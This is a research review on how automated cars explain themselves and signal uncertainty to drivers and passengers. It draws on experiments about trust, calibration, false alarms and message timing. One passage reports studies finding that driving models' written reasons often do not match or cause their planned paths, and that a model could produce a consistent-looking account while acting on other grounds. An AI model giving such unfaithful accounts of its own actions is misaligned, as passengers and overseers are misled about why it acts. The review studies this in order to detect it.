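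When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, a cyclist instead of a pedestrian. The third got both wrong: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." After each video, people rated the car and chose whether they would rather rely on it or drive themselves in that situation.

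| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every step down in the table is statistically significant. Unsurprisingly, people disliked false explanations, but they also lost confidence in the driving, which had not changed. When asked afterwards what had influenced their choices, they rated the accuracy of the explanations above the car's driving ability. (The experiment varied only the explanations, which probably made them seem more important.)

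Kaufman and colleagues then examined what affected the ratings. Some of the false descriptions of the car's action would have meant a crash if they had been true, while others would have meant only a wrong turn. Participants had also rated how risky and how difficult each scene would be in real life.

| Outcome | False action would have caused a crash | Riskier scene | More difficult scene |
|---|---|---|---|
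| Comfort | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | Lower | No significant effect |
| Choosing to rely on the car | No significant effect | Less often | More often |
| Satisfaction | Lower | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Confidence in driving | Lower | Lower | No significant effect |

The last two columns describe the scenes, regardless of whether the explanation was correct. Risk and difficulty usually rise together, but they had opposite effects on people's choices. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people fear being hurt by a malfunction in risky scenes and doubt their own driving ability in difficult ones.

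A wrong reason also reduced comfort more in difficult scenes and less in risky ones. The smaller drop in risky scenes doesn't seem to be because people were already too uneasy to lose much comfort, since the pattern did not appear when both the action and the reason were wrong. The scene changed the effect of this worse error in only one way, with people judging the explanation a little less harshly when the driving was difficult. These smaller findings need to be replicated before anyone designs interfaces around them.

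Kaufman and colleagues showed participants the same scene three times with incompatible explanations, which made the errors hard to miss, so the experiment may exaggerate how much such errors would affect people on a real trip. They sensibly advise companies to deploy explanations only when confident of their accuracy. However, the study did not test a version without explanations, so it cannot show whether an unreliable explanation is worse than none.

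In an unfamiliar situation, an error in an explanation could cause undertrust if people notice it and overtrust if they don't. Anyone watching the road can tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but a passenger in fog or looking at a phone may believe a message that confuses the two. Kaufman and colleagues cite work in other fields in which non-experts tended to accept wrong explanations.

### Plausible reasons and real causes

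People would be right to lose some confidence in the driving if the software that steers the car had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. But if that software had recognised the pedestrian correctly and a separate program had made the mistake when writing the explanation, the driving would be as good as before. Passengers cannot tell which program made the mistake.

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause of the car's action. Suppose a car stops behind an ambulance only because a van between them has stopped. The explanation "Stopping for an ambulance" would fit everything the passenger could see, but it would be unfaithful. The passenger might conclude that the car recognises ambulances and rely on it to stop for one when there is no van. One test is to remove the ambulance from the camera images and change nothing else. If the car still stops, the ambulance was not necessary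 for the stop.

The simplest way to keep explanations faithful is to use fixed templates tied to states of the driving software. For example, the car might play "Ambulance stopped ahead" only if the software has classified an object as an ambulance and is braking for it. Engineers can check a short list of templates one by one. A message can still be wrong if the software misclassifies the object or if engineers link the message to the wrong signal. Yang and colleagues' lane-marking symbol, also a fixed message, often failed to change when the markings became hard to detect. Templates also cover only what someone anticipated, so the best available sentence for a heap covered by a tarpaulin might be "Obstacle ahead."

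A language model can describe the heap and answer questions such as "Why are we still waiting?" *What's Happening* (2025) tested a model used this way in ordinary surroundings, low visibility and emergency braking. Trust rose by more than 8 per cent on average, and by more than 30 per cent in ordinary surroundings. If the first figure is a simple average of the three conditions, there was no net gain across low visibility and emergency braking, the conditions that matter most in an emergency.

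Trust ratings don't measure whether an explanation is faithful. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more direct check, in which researchers asked a model to explain recorded driving scenes and then tested its answers with follow-up questions about causes and alternatives. The paper argues that a model without the necessary knowledge should give no explanation rather than make one up.

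The accuracy and risks of a language model's explanations depend on how the model connects to the driving software. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (Hardin, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, distinguishes three arrangements. The first is a talking assistant that can only observe the car's behavior, as a passenger would, though people may mistake its guesses for inside knowledge. The second receives some information from the driving system, such as which parts of the camera image influenced it. The third is part of the driving system itself. This should allow the most accurate explanations, but it creates a new danger that a passenger's complaint about cautious driving could make the car drive more aggressively.

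Even the third arrangement does not guarantee faithfulness. Some recent driving software uses a vision-language-action model, a single AI model that takes in camera images, writes a description or reason, and then produces a path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models by rewriting their reasons, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and letting the model plan again from the same images. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

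Alpamayo-1.5, a model from NVIDIA, responded most strongly. When the researchers changed the decision in the text, its path moved by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved without camera images. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the text was removed or replaced with meaningless filler than when its meaning changed. A model can respond weakly to the text and still drive well. If someone inserts "the path is clear" while a pedestrian is in view, the model should follow the cameras. But if the text has little influence on the path, people should not treat it as the reason for the path.

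Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited statements matched their paths. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side, left or right, in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The test may wrongly count some small movements as mismatches, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left could still end up on the left. A match also does not prove that a statement is faithful. Changing AutoVLA's words had little effect on its path even though the two usually matched, perhaps because both followed from the same images and navigation instruction.

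When the researchers erased an object given as the reason in a model's explanation, such as a stopped truck, the new explanation no longer mentioned it. This is encouraging because it means the explanations were based on the scene. But the model's new path did not always match its new explanation.

A model that drives well does not necessarily give good reasons for its driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what was influencing a car. In the ambulance example, the ambulance is an active cause, a paramedic on the pavement could become one by stepping into the road, and a car parked across the street is irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance, which was about 46 per cent because most questions had only two possible answers. The models' scores did not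 correlate significantly with the accuracy of their planned paths.

Developers can train models to give more coherent reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Alpamayo before and after a stage of training that rewards better results. In 200 scenes, the later version often planned better paths even where its reasons had not improved or did not fit the scene. They then built a second model that checks whether the description follows from the camera image, the justification from the description, and the path from the justification. Training a driving model to satisfy this checker raised its faithfulness score by 4 per cent over one comparison method and 18 per cent over another. The score measures consistency, and Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a consistent account while choosing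 its path in some other way.

For the stop behind the ambulance, this evidence favours fixed sentences for the action and the instruction, triggered by the braking command and the person's role. The interface should name the ambulance as the reason only if the software stopped for it. Otherwise, "Stopping. Ambulance ahead." gives both facts without linking them, although many people will still infer that the ambulance caused the stop. A language model could still answer passengers' questions from a record of what the driving software detected and did, provided that it indicates when the record doesn't contain the answer.

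## Showing uncertainty and system limits

The message "Stopping. Ambulance ahead." sounds equally definite whether the software rated an ambulance as nearly certain or only as the most likely of several possibilities. People may need to know which, because a car does not always make mistakes where they would expect. In the University of Queensland's (2026) account of 100 days with a self-driving car, the car often drove so precisely that a person could hardly match it, but it also made surprising and sometimes dangerous mistakes in situations that human drivers handle almost automatically. A fallback user who looked up only when the road seemed difficult would miss those mistakes.

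### Four kinds of uncertainty

In a hypothetical example, an automated car is approaching a narrow bridge on a country road at dusk as snow starts to fall. It cannot tell whether a dark shape on the verge is a deer or a bush (uncertainty about an object), or whether a cyclist it has correctly identified will pull out before the bridge (uncertainty about what others will do). It also has no good estimate of how well its tyres will grip if it brakes (uncertainty about its own ability). Its makers designed it for light snow but not heavy snow, and its cameras cannot measure exactly where one becomes the other, so the car may be about to leave its operational design domain or may already have left it.

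A fallback user would do something different in each case. They should look at the verge to check the shape, and pay a little more attention to the road ahead because of the cyclist. The car can deal with the poor grip by slowing down, but the snow means that the person may soon have to drive. A gauge of overall uncertainty would look the same every time. *Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, defines uncertainty broadly enough to cover all these cases, as any doubt that enters a system while it collects data, processes them and produces an output, but their own display combined everything into one number.

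Some commercial screens already show uncertainty about what an object is. *Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) notes that Tesla's and Waymo's displays distinguish an object the software has recognised as a dog, cat or deer from one that appears only as an ambiguous white dot. That helps when the software can't identify a shape on the verge, but not when it can't predict what a cyclist will do, because the cyclist's symbol would still look clear. In *Trust calibration through perceptual and predictive information of the external context* (Gao, Chen and colleagues), drivers matched their trust to the risk around them only when a panel showed both what was there and what was likely to happen.

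Some system limits are known in advance. If the system works only on motorways and the motorway ends in four kilometres, the interface can use map data to warn the driver of this limit. Showing the approaching end as falling confidence would make a known boundary look like a malfunction.

### What a confidence score measures

Engineers can easily display a confidence score, because most recognition software already produces one. But a score of 90 per cent may not mean the software is right nine times out of ten.

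A neural network that classifies objects typically gives each possible label a raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the tarpaulin-covered heap on the motorway scores 4 for "vehicle", 1 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "animal". The results are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the confidence in "vehicle" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94 per cent.

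None of the labels on the list fits the heap, and the 94 per cent measures only how far "vehicle" outscored the others. The figure also depends on the scale of the raw scores. If an engineer halves all three scores, "vehicle" still scores highest and the car drives in the same way, but the confidence drops to 74 per cent.

A score is calibrated if predictions with a score of 90 per cent are right 90 per cent of the time, and so on for every other score. Engineers can check this by grouping past predictions by score and counting how many in each group were right. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number. Engineers choose that number so that the resulting percentages fit the results on scenes where they know the answers.

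That correction is only as reliable as the scenes used to make it. Suppose that of 1,000 predictions with a score of 90 per cent, 950 come from familiar roads, where 874 are right, and 50 come from unfamiliar ones, where 26 are right. Exactly 900 of the 1,000 are right, so the score passes the test, even though barely half of the predictions on unfamiliar roads are right. A driver who learned to believe the score on ordinary trips would trust it far too much on unfamiliar roads.

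A well-calibrated confidence score for a label shows how likely the label is to be correct, not how likely the outcome is to be safe. If the software cannot distinguish a deer from a large dog, the car should brake for either, so the uncertainty hardly matters. The software also gives no confidence score to an object it fails to detect.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Researchers began testing whether drivers could use information about an automated system's uncertainty and limits before cars offered much of it. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) put people in a simulator with a highly automated car and gave them other tasks to do. When the automation was uncertain, some drivers saw a schematic face with an uncertain expression on the dashboard, while the others saw no symbol. Everyone drove with both a more reliable and a less reliable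 version of the automation.

When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol kept a longer time to collision (the time left before impact if nothing changes speed or direction) than drivers without it. They also appeared to have better situation awareness and to understand better that the car could fail. They still trusted and accepted the automation more than drivers without the symbol.

In the same year, Helldin, Falkman and colleagues replaced the on-off symbol with seven bars on the dashboard, each standing for one level of the car's ability. According to Kunze and colleagues, drivers with the bars spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, yet took over faster when they had to. A fallback user wants a display with both effects, since it lets them stop watching when the car can handle the driving. But the drivers with the bars trusted the car less than those without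 them.

Kunze and colleagues then tested whether people would adjust to several levels of uncertainty during one drive. They recruited 34 people, with an average age of 31, for a 20-minute trip in a simulator with a mock-up Land Rover cockpit. The car drove itself along a British motorway at 70 miles per hour while the participants searched for targets on a tablet. Fog thickened and thinned in four steps, with visibility between about 1,000 and 90 metres. Because fog impairs laser sensors, it gave a believable reason for the car to become less reliable.

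One group had a drawing of a heartbeat on the dashboard, with a number beside it. The rate was 50 beats per minute in clear air and rose through 80 and 110 to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. The researchers chose a heartbeat because a person's pulse rises under stress, and because people find it hard to tell similar facial expressions apart.

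At the end, in thick fog, a takeover request sounded seven seconds before the car would have hit a stationary vehicle, while another car was passing on the right. Drivers with the heartbeat did not react significantly sooner (2.1 seconds versus 2.4), but they handled the takeover better. Their shortest time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the other group, and they swerved less sharply. They probably had a better idea of what was around them, since they had answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation earlier.

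The experimenter also asked people at intervals how much, in per cent, they trusted the car to drive safely. Ratings fell as the fog thickened, but only in the group with the heartbeat, even though everyone could see the fog through the windscreen. The display may have helped mainly by showing people that fog was a problem for the car as well as for them, or simply by making busy people look up.

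Before the takeover request, however, drivers spent 12 per cent of their time looking at the heartbeat display and completed fewer searches than the other group, even when the air was clear. They also reported more effort and disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would keep checking for months in a car that rarely failed.

The experiment also made the display look better than a real one could be. All participants met the fog in the same order, and the car failed only once, when the heartbeat had been at its maximum for about 40 seconds, so the display predicted the failure perfectly. No participant experienced a failure in clear air with the heartbeat at 50 beats per minute, when a reassuring display would do harm.

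### Why trust rose in one experiment and fell in another

Beller and colleagues' symbol raised trust and Helldin and colleagues' bars lowered it, but both helped drivers respond. These results are easier to reconcile if trust can mean trust in the car's ability at a given moment or in the system as a whole. Participants in the heartbeat experiment rated how much they trusted the car at that moment, so their ratings followed the weather. A rating of the whole system can also reflect gratitude for a useful warning, even from someone who doubts the car can cope with the fog.

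A display's measured effect on average trust also depends on the mix of driving conditions. For example, a driver whose display leads them to trust the car at 90 out of 100 in clear air and 40 in fog would average 80 on a trip that is four-fifths clear and 50 on one that is four-fifths foggy. Compared with a driver who has no display and answers 70 throughout, the display would seem to raise trust on the first trip and lower it on the second, even though trust in each condition is the same on both trips.

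The form of the display may also contribute. A symbol that appears only in unclear situations makes the system seem faultless the rest of the time, whereas a row of bars that stays visible reminds drivers throughout that the system can fail. No experiment has compared these explanations directly, but each is another reason not to judge an uncertainty display by average trust.

All three experiments gave drivers another task, and the benefit may depend on that. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Telling them how confident the automation was did not improve their accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The paper suggests that people with no competing task have time to check the advice themselves and don't need the confidence figure. By that reasoning, a fallback user who is reading would benefit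 more from an uncertainty display than a supervising driver, who should already be watching the road.

### When most warnings are wrong

A real display will sometimes show low confidence when nothing is wrong. In an invented example, a car runs into trouble in 1 of every 1,000 scenes. The software warns of low confidence in 95 per cent of those scenes and also, mistakenly, in 1 per cent of the others. Over 100,000 scenes, this gives:

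| Invented figures | Trouble | No trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No warning | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 warnings, or about 9 per cent, are correct. The detector is good, but scenes without trouble are so common that false warnings in 1 per cent of them far outnumber the real problems. If drivers come to act on warnings about as often as the warnings are correct, they will act on roughly 8 of the 95 correct ones.

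A warning raises the chance of trouble from 0.1 per cent to nearly 9 per cent, so drivers would be wrong to ignore it. That chance is too low to justify grabbing the wheel but high enough to justify looking at the road. If every such warning is presented as an alarm, drivers will soon learn to disregard it. They may keep responding to a quiet signal that only requires a glance, even if it is wrong about ten times out of eleven.

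In a scene without a warning, the chance of trouble is only about 1 in 20,000, so people are right to relax, but they will be unprepared for the five problems the car misses. Engineers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed problems, or the reverse. If a stricter setting cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent but caught only 80 per cent of problems, 44 per cent of warnings would be correct, but the car would miss 20 problems instead of five.

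The same warning is also more likely to be correct where trouble is more common, as it may be in unfamiliar surroundings. If trouble occurred in 1 of every 20 scenes at roadworks, and the detector worked as well there as elsewhere (which is optimistic), about 83 per cent of its warnings there would be correct. A commuter who had learned over months that warnings come to nothing would bring the habit of ignoring them to roadworks, where most are correct. A stronger signal at roadworks would therefore make sense, even for the same confidence score.

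Drivers seem to respond this way. *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications (2017)* used an automated car that sometimes drifted out of its lane. When notices of reduced confidence coincided perfectly with the need to take over, fewer drivers responded late. When the notices matched that need poorly and drivers could not see why the car would drift, they were least likely to take over before the drift began, and some responded later. Yet drivers judged the notices useful and acceptable in every condition, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

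*Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (Lee and Pitts, *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, January 2026) reports an experiment in which 20 people used a simulated semi-autonomous car whose confidence display was only sometimes accurate. When the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability, people trusted the system more and made more correct decisions about whether to take over. Counting correct decisions is a better test than counting takeovers, because some takeovers are mistakes. The size of the benefit is uncertain with so few participants. But the result fits Beller and colleagues' finding that showing a car's uncertainty can increase trust, and adds the condition that the display must match the car's actual reliability.

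People can also respond to unreliable information by turning off the system that provides it. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* describes Thatcham Research's tests of systems that display the current speed limit. The worst car showed the wrong limit in about one in four key situations where the limit changed, and the best in about one in ten. A driver who switches off a system because of its errors also loses its correct information, though the systems tested were not confidence displays.

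### Icons, bars, colours, words and vibration

An icon like Beller and colleagues' face is quick to read, and drivers need to attend to it only when it appears. However, it cannot show that conditions are getting worse, and its usefulness depends heavily on where engineers set the threshold for displaying it. The lane-marking symbol that Yang and colleagues checked had this weakness.

Bars can show a gradual decline, which gives a fallback user time to put down a book. But Luo and colleagues point out that a bar is ambiguous without reference points, since four bars out of seven might mean "fine" or "get ready". A percentage avoids that problem, but it looks like a measured probability even when it is an uncalibrated score. Reading either display also takes time that the person could spend watching the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs (2024)* tested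 designs that put the person's other activity on the head-up display, so that their eyes already point towards the road when the uncertainty signal appears.

People can notice changes in colour and light at the edge of their vision, so using these signals would remove much of the checking that people disliked in the heartbeat experiment. *Evaluation of variables for the communication of uncertainties* (Kunze, 2018) compared changes in brightness, hue, position, size, pulse frequency and movement speed. Participants found all of these except position to be logical signs of uncertainty, and found changes in pulse frequency the most disruptive to another task. Because disruption is useful only when doubt is serious, a strip of light could change hue slowly as conditions worsen and begin to pulse only when the person should look up.

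Words are the only one of these forms that can easily distinguish all four kinds of uncertainty. "Lane markings hard to see" directs attention to the road surface, and "Heavy snow may end automated driving" tells a fallback user what to prepare for. Words take longer to absorb than a colour, and like any explanation they can be convincing but wrong. Short fixed phrases convey uncertainty better than adjectives such as "fairly confident", which people interpret differently.

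Seat vibration can alert someone whose eyes and ears are busy. It can convey perhaps two or three levels of urgency, but not the reason for the alert. If the car also uses vibration for takeover requests, people may mistake a signal of mild uncertainty for a request to take over. Vibration seems best as a prompt to look at a display that explains the reason.

A light that changes slowly with the conditions, plus a short phrase when the cause becomes clear, would be reasonable for a fallback user on the snowy road. A supervising driver needs less, perhaps only a mark on the object or lane line in doubt.

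### What a passenger gains

A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, so a falling confidence score gives them a reason to worry but no way to act on it. Pedestrians cannot control the car either, which makes Luo and colleagues' experiment with them a useful comparison. Twenty-six people aged 18 to 34 crossed a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car, which projected a green zebra crossing onto the road to show that it was giving way. In some trials, a screen on the car's front also read "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of either 90 or 20 per cent. In others, the car showed its level of confidence only by braking unevenly. In the low-confidence version, it slowed sharply, sped up again and then stopped.

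People preferred the percentage and found it clearer than the uneven braking, and they viewed the car more positively when it showed higher confidence. But the car stopped in every trial, so the percentage never predicted what it would do. People also were not told what the percentage meant. Twenty per cent could have meant the chance that a person was there, that the person wanted to cross, or that the car would stop. A pedestrian can still respond to a low figure by staying on the kerb, but a passenger is already in the car and doesn't have that option.

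Passengers can use information about the car's uncertainty when it affects a choice they can still make. Before driving into snow, for example, the car could offer to end the trip at a station and warn that it may have to stop further on. A passenger who knows the road might report that a bridge floods or that the council has closed it. Advance notice of hard braking also gives people time to sit back and fasten a child's belt. For brief doubts, such as whether a shape on the verge is a deer, the car should slow down. Any message should give the action and the condition, such as "Slowing. Poor visibility."

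It is unclear whether even this would alarm passengers. In the fog experiment, drivers who watched the simulated heartbeat speed up reported no more frustration than the others, and their own hearts beat no faster. But those drivers had a steering wheel in front of them, so the result may not apply to passengers.

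## Avoiding overload as risk and attention change

A message such as "Slowing. Poor visibility." takes only about two seconds to say, but a car that announced every slowdown, lane change and delay could easily interrupt a half-hour city ride thirty times. Its passenger might stop listening and miss an important message. An interface therefore has to leave most events unmentioned. Which ones it can safely leave out depends on how much is at stake and what the person is doing, and both can change within seconds.

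### How messages overload people

Most people can scan the road while listening to the radio, but not while reading. Psychologists explain this with multiple resource theory, which holds that people have separate mental resources and that two tasks interfere most when both need the same one. Driving mainly occupies the eyes, so drivers should respond better to a spoken alert than to a written one. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 people driving at 120 km/h on a simulated motorway. As an emergency vehicle approached from behind, half heard a voice asking them to make way, and half saw the same words on the instrument panel. Drivers who heard the alert delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for those who saw it.

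Someone watching a film in an automated car is using their ears as well as their eyes. In *Non-Emergency Notification Timing for Drivers Doing Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Gupta and Martelaro (2025) had 22 people use a tablet during simulated automated drives. Every few minutes, a sound played and grew louder until they answered it. People took 6.0 seconds to notice it while watching video lectures, 4.1 seconds while playing a game and 3.9 seconds while reading. If the car controls the screen, pausing the film might get a viewer's attention faster than a voice would.

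A message can also disrupt a person's task beyond the time it takes to hear, depending on when it arrives. Someone adding up columns of expenses must remember the subtotal or start again if interrupted partway down a column, but loses almost nothing if interrupted between columns. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of research on computers and phones, traces this idea to Miyata and Norman, who argued in 1986 that interruptions disturb people less in some phases of a task than in others. Experiments in 2000 and 2001 supported their argument. Later software was designed to detect breakpoints, the gaps between steps of a task, and hold messages until then.

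Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019), in *Interrupted by my car?*, argue that people tend to switch back and forth between tasks instead of dropping one for another, so it may be unrealistic to expect an immediate and correct response when a car asks someone to drive. Some interruption is useful for a fallback user. In the takeover experiment that *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) describes, people who more often broke off from their other task drove better after taking over.

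Frequent messages lose their effect even when all of them are true. This is habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that is not caused by tired senses or muscles. *Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* describes it as a learning process that leads people to ignore what an interface shows them. False alarms are a separate problem because they give people a reason to disbelieve the signal. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023) found that false alerts made drivers worse at moving over. The 2026 experiment tested whether the timing of the false alert mattered.

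Each driver in the later experiment received three alerts, one of them false. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed that emergency vehicle by 1.6 seconds. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the first real one by 8.5 seconds. By the last alert, which was true for everyone, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, and the order of the alerts no longer made a significant difference. A false alarm seems to do most harm when it is a person's first experience of the signal, and a single true alert undid much of that harm.

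### Deciding whether to speak

Standards already help engineers decide which of two competing messages should go first. In an ISO (2021) procedure, still current after a 2026 review, evaluators rate how critical and how urgent each message is in a defined driving situation. The ratings produce a priority index. According to Standardland's Czech summary of the standard, this index determines which message takes precedence when several arrive at once. SAE has a similar index.

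But a message with no competitor may still not be worth an interruption. To decide that, an interface needs answers to five questions:

- How serious could it be if the person does not know?
- How much time is left to use the information?
- What can this person do with it?
- Can they already see what is happening?
- Will the information still be useful later?

The interface should speak immediately if the event is serious and the person has to act, brace or stay put before a better moment to speak is likely to come. If the information can wait, the interface should hold it until that better moment. If the person may wonder about something but doesn't need to do anything, the interface can show the information silently, as text, an icon or a light. It should not report minor events that are obvious or will be over before anyone could use the information.

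An interface can delay a message for no longer than the time left minus the time needed to deliver the message and respond to it. For example, suppose a parked lorry is blocking a robotaxi's drop-off point, 90 seconds away. If the message takes 5 seconds and the passenger needs 25 seconds to choose another place, the car can wait up to 60 seconds for a pause in what the passenger is doing. If no pause comes, it should check that the lorry is still there and, if so, give the message anyway.

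For a robotaxi passenger, the procedure gives these results:

| Event | How serious | Time left | What the passenger can do | Already visible? | Useful later? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival six minutes late | Minor for most people | Minutes | Tell someone, change plans | No | Yes | Wait |
| Work zone, passenger watching the road | Minor if the car can cope | Seconds | Nothing | Yes | Hardly | Show silently |
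| Emergency vehicle approaching from behind | Potentially serious | Seconds | Stay seated, expect a sudden stop or swerve | Often not | No | Speak now |
| Sensor failure that forces a stop | Potentially serious | Seconds | Stay inside, keep the belt on | No | The reason is, the instruction isn't | Speak now, explain later |

How urgently a car should alert its passenger depends on details that a list of event types would miss. A late arrival becomes serious if the passenger has a train to catch, but the car may not have that information. A sensor failure needs only a silent notice if other sensors cover the same area and the car can continue safely at a lower speed.

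The person's role can also change the decision. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* notes that manufacturers do not currently intend such systems for construction zones, so a supervising driver needs a prompt at a work zone even though the zone is visible. A fallback user may need one because they could soon have to take over. In *Time to Focus on the Road*, Lim, Kim and Lee (2025) are designing a version of this prompt called a "monitoring request", which directs attention to the road before a possible takeover and varies with urgency and criticality.

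Drivers who have to clear a lane also need more notice of an emergency vehicle than passengers do. In surveys of 309 people who had tried emergency vehicle alerts in simulators, drivers preferred to be alerted 15 to 20 seconds before the vehicle caught up with them, so Weibull and colleagues chose 18 seconds.

### What selective speech gained and lost

Hamid and colleagues designed When2Talk to compare a car that speaks at every event with one that speaks only at selected events. They put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the front passenger seat of a simulated driverless car, using a virtual-reality headset that also let them see their own hands and phone. At different times, participants watched the road, did a counting task on the phone with regular advertisement breaks, or watched a video without breaks. One high-priority and one low-priority event occurred during each activity.

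On one set of rides, a recorded voice announced every event as it began. On the other set, the researchers had decided in advance whether the voice would speak at once, 20 seconds later or not at all. Everyone experienced both sets, about half in each order. The wording and voice were identical whenever both cars spoke. After each event, people rated the car's communication from 1 to 7. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the car that always spoke, and the number after it is for the selective car.

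| Event (activity) | Selective car | Interruption | Usefulness | Appropriateness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing (road) | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 | 4.66 → 4.46 | 5.29 → 4.63 |
| Work zone (road) | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 | 4.37 → 4.61 | 5.05 → 4.71 |
| Mild slowdown (video) | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 | 3.68 → 5.20 | 4.29 → 4.98 |
| Later arrival (counting) | Waited | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 | 4.17 → 5.20 | 4.44 → 4.88 |
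| Blocked drop-off (video) | Waited | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 | 4.05 → 5.00 | 4.73 → 5.00 |
| Emergency vehicle (counting) | Spoke at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.56 |
| Average | | 3.71 → 2.14 | 4.51 → 3.71 | 4.50 → 5.09 | 4.95 → 4.96 |

When the car spoke only about selected events, it interrupted people much less and their average trust did not change, but they found it less useful. Nearly all of the drop in usefulness came from the three events where the car stayed silent. Waiting to speak reduced interruption by 1.5 to 1.8 points without significantly reducing usefulness, and people judged it more appropriate than speaking immediately.

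The questions' wording partly explains the results for silence. People rated whether the car's communication had unnecessarily interrupted them and whether it had been useful for understanding the event. A silent car is almost bound to score low on both. The results for waiting are more informative because people heard the same message in both conditions.

For the emergency vehicle, both cars played the same message at the same moment, but people rated it 0.56 points more interruptive in the selective car. This gives an idea of how much ratings can shift for reasons other than the message or its timing. Perhaps a voice is more noticeable on a quiet ride. Although average trust was unchanged, the effect of selective speech on trust depended significantly on the event's priority and on the activity. None of the differences for single events was significant.

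Passengers who had little trust in automated vehicles before the rides valued silence less. Initial trust correlated strongly with how much better or worse participants rated the silent responses than the spoken ones for appropriateness (0.78), trust (0.79) and usefulness (0.71), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It didn't correlate significantly with the difference in their ratings for interruption. So there is no sign that wary passengers were less bothered by speech, but their comments suggest that they wanted spoken confirmation, which trusting passengers didn't seem to need. One participant explained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

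It is reasonable for passengers to want the car to say when it has detected a pedestrian. If the car is silent, they cannot tell whether it has detected the pedestrian until it starts to brake. When the spoken announcements stop, a passenger who already assumes that the car detects pedestrians loses little, but one who doubts it loses the only early evidence of whether it does.

The headset also measured people's pupils while they watched the road, and found that they widened more when the car stayed silent. During the pedestrian event, pupils widened by 0.16 millimetres without the voice and narrowed slightly with it. Hamid and colleagues conclude that people kept responding to events without narration. But wider pupils can also indicate effort or unease, so some passengers may have been working harder to judge whether the car would stop.

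Each combination of activity and priority had only one event, and the selective car always responded to it in the same way. The experiment therefore cannot show whether silence suited the slowdown because the event was minor, because people were watching a video, or because of something particular to that scene. The policy was fixed and written by hand, so nobody tested whether software could recognise the event and the activity correctly. The car also responded properly to every event, so the study cannot show the effect of silence when a car has missed something.

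Hamid and colleagues recommend separating acknowledgement from explanation, so that a car can briefly confirm that it has detected something important and give the details later or not at all. For the visible work zone, a small icon might provide this confirmation without a voice. This is the reason to choose a silent display there over no message at all, though the experiment did not include a silent display.

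### How long a message can wait

Delaying a prompt can reduce workload, but it doesn't help if the information arrives too late to be useful. In *Proactive Artificial Intelligence* (Piersigilli and Caruso, 2026), 28 students took a sightseeing trip in a virtual self-driving car. Prompts about attractions, commercial offers, safety or fatigue appeared before, during or after the relevant event, and the students answered yes or no. Workload was highest during the event (4.17) and lowest after it (3.54). But prompts after the event also scored lowest for trust (4.90, compared with 5.43 before the event) and usefulness (3.98, compared with 4.95).

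These results are compatible with When2Talk, where the delayed messages were about a later arrival and a blocked drop-off point. People could still use that information after 20 seconds, whereas a recommendation to look at a building is of little use once the car has passed it. A designer who measured only workload would miss this difference and favor giving advice too late for people to follow.

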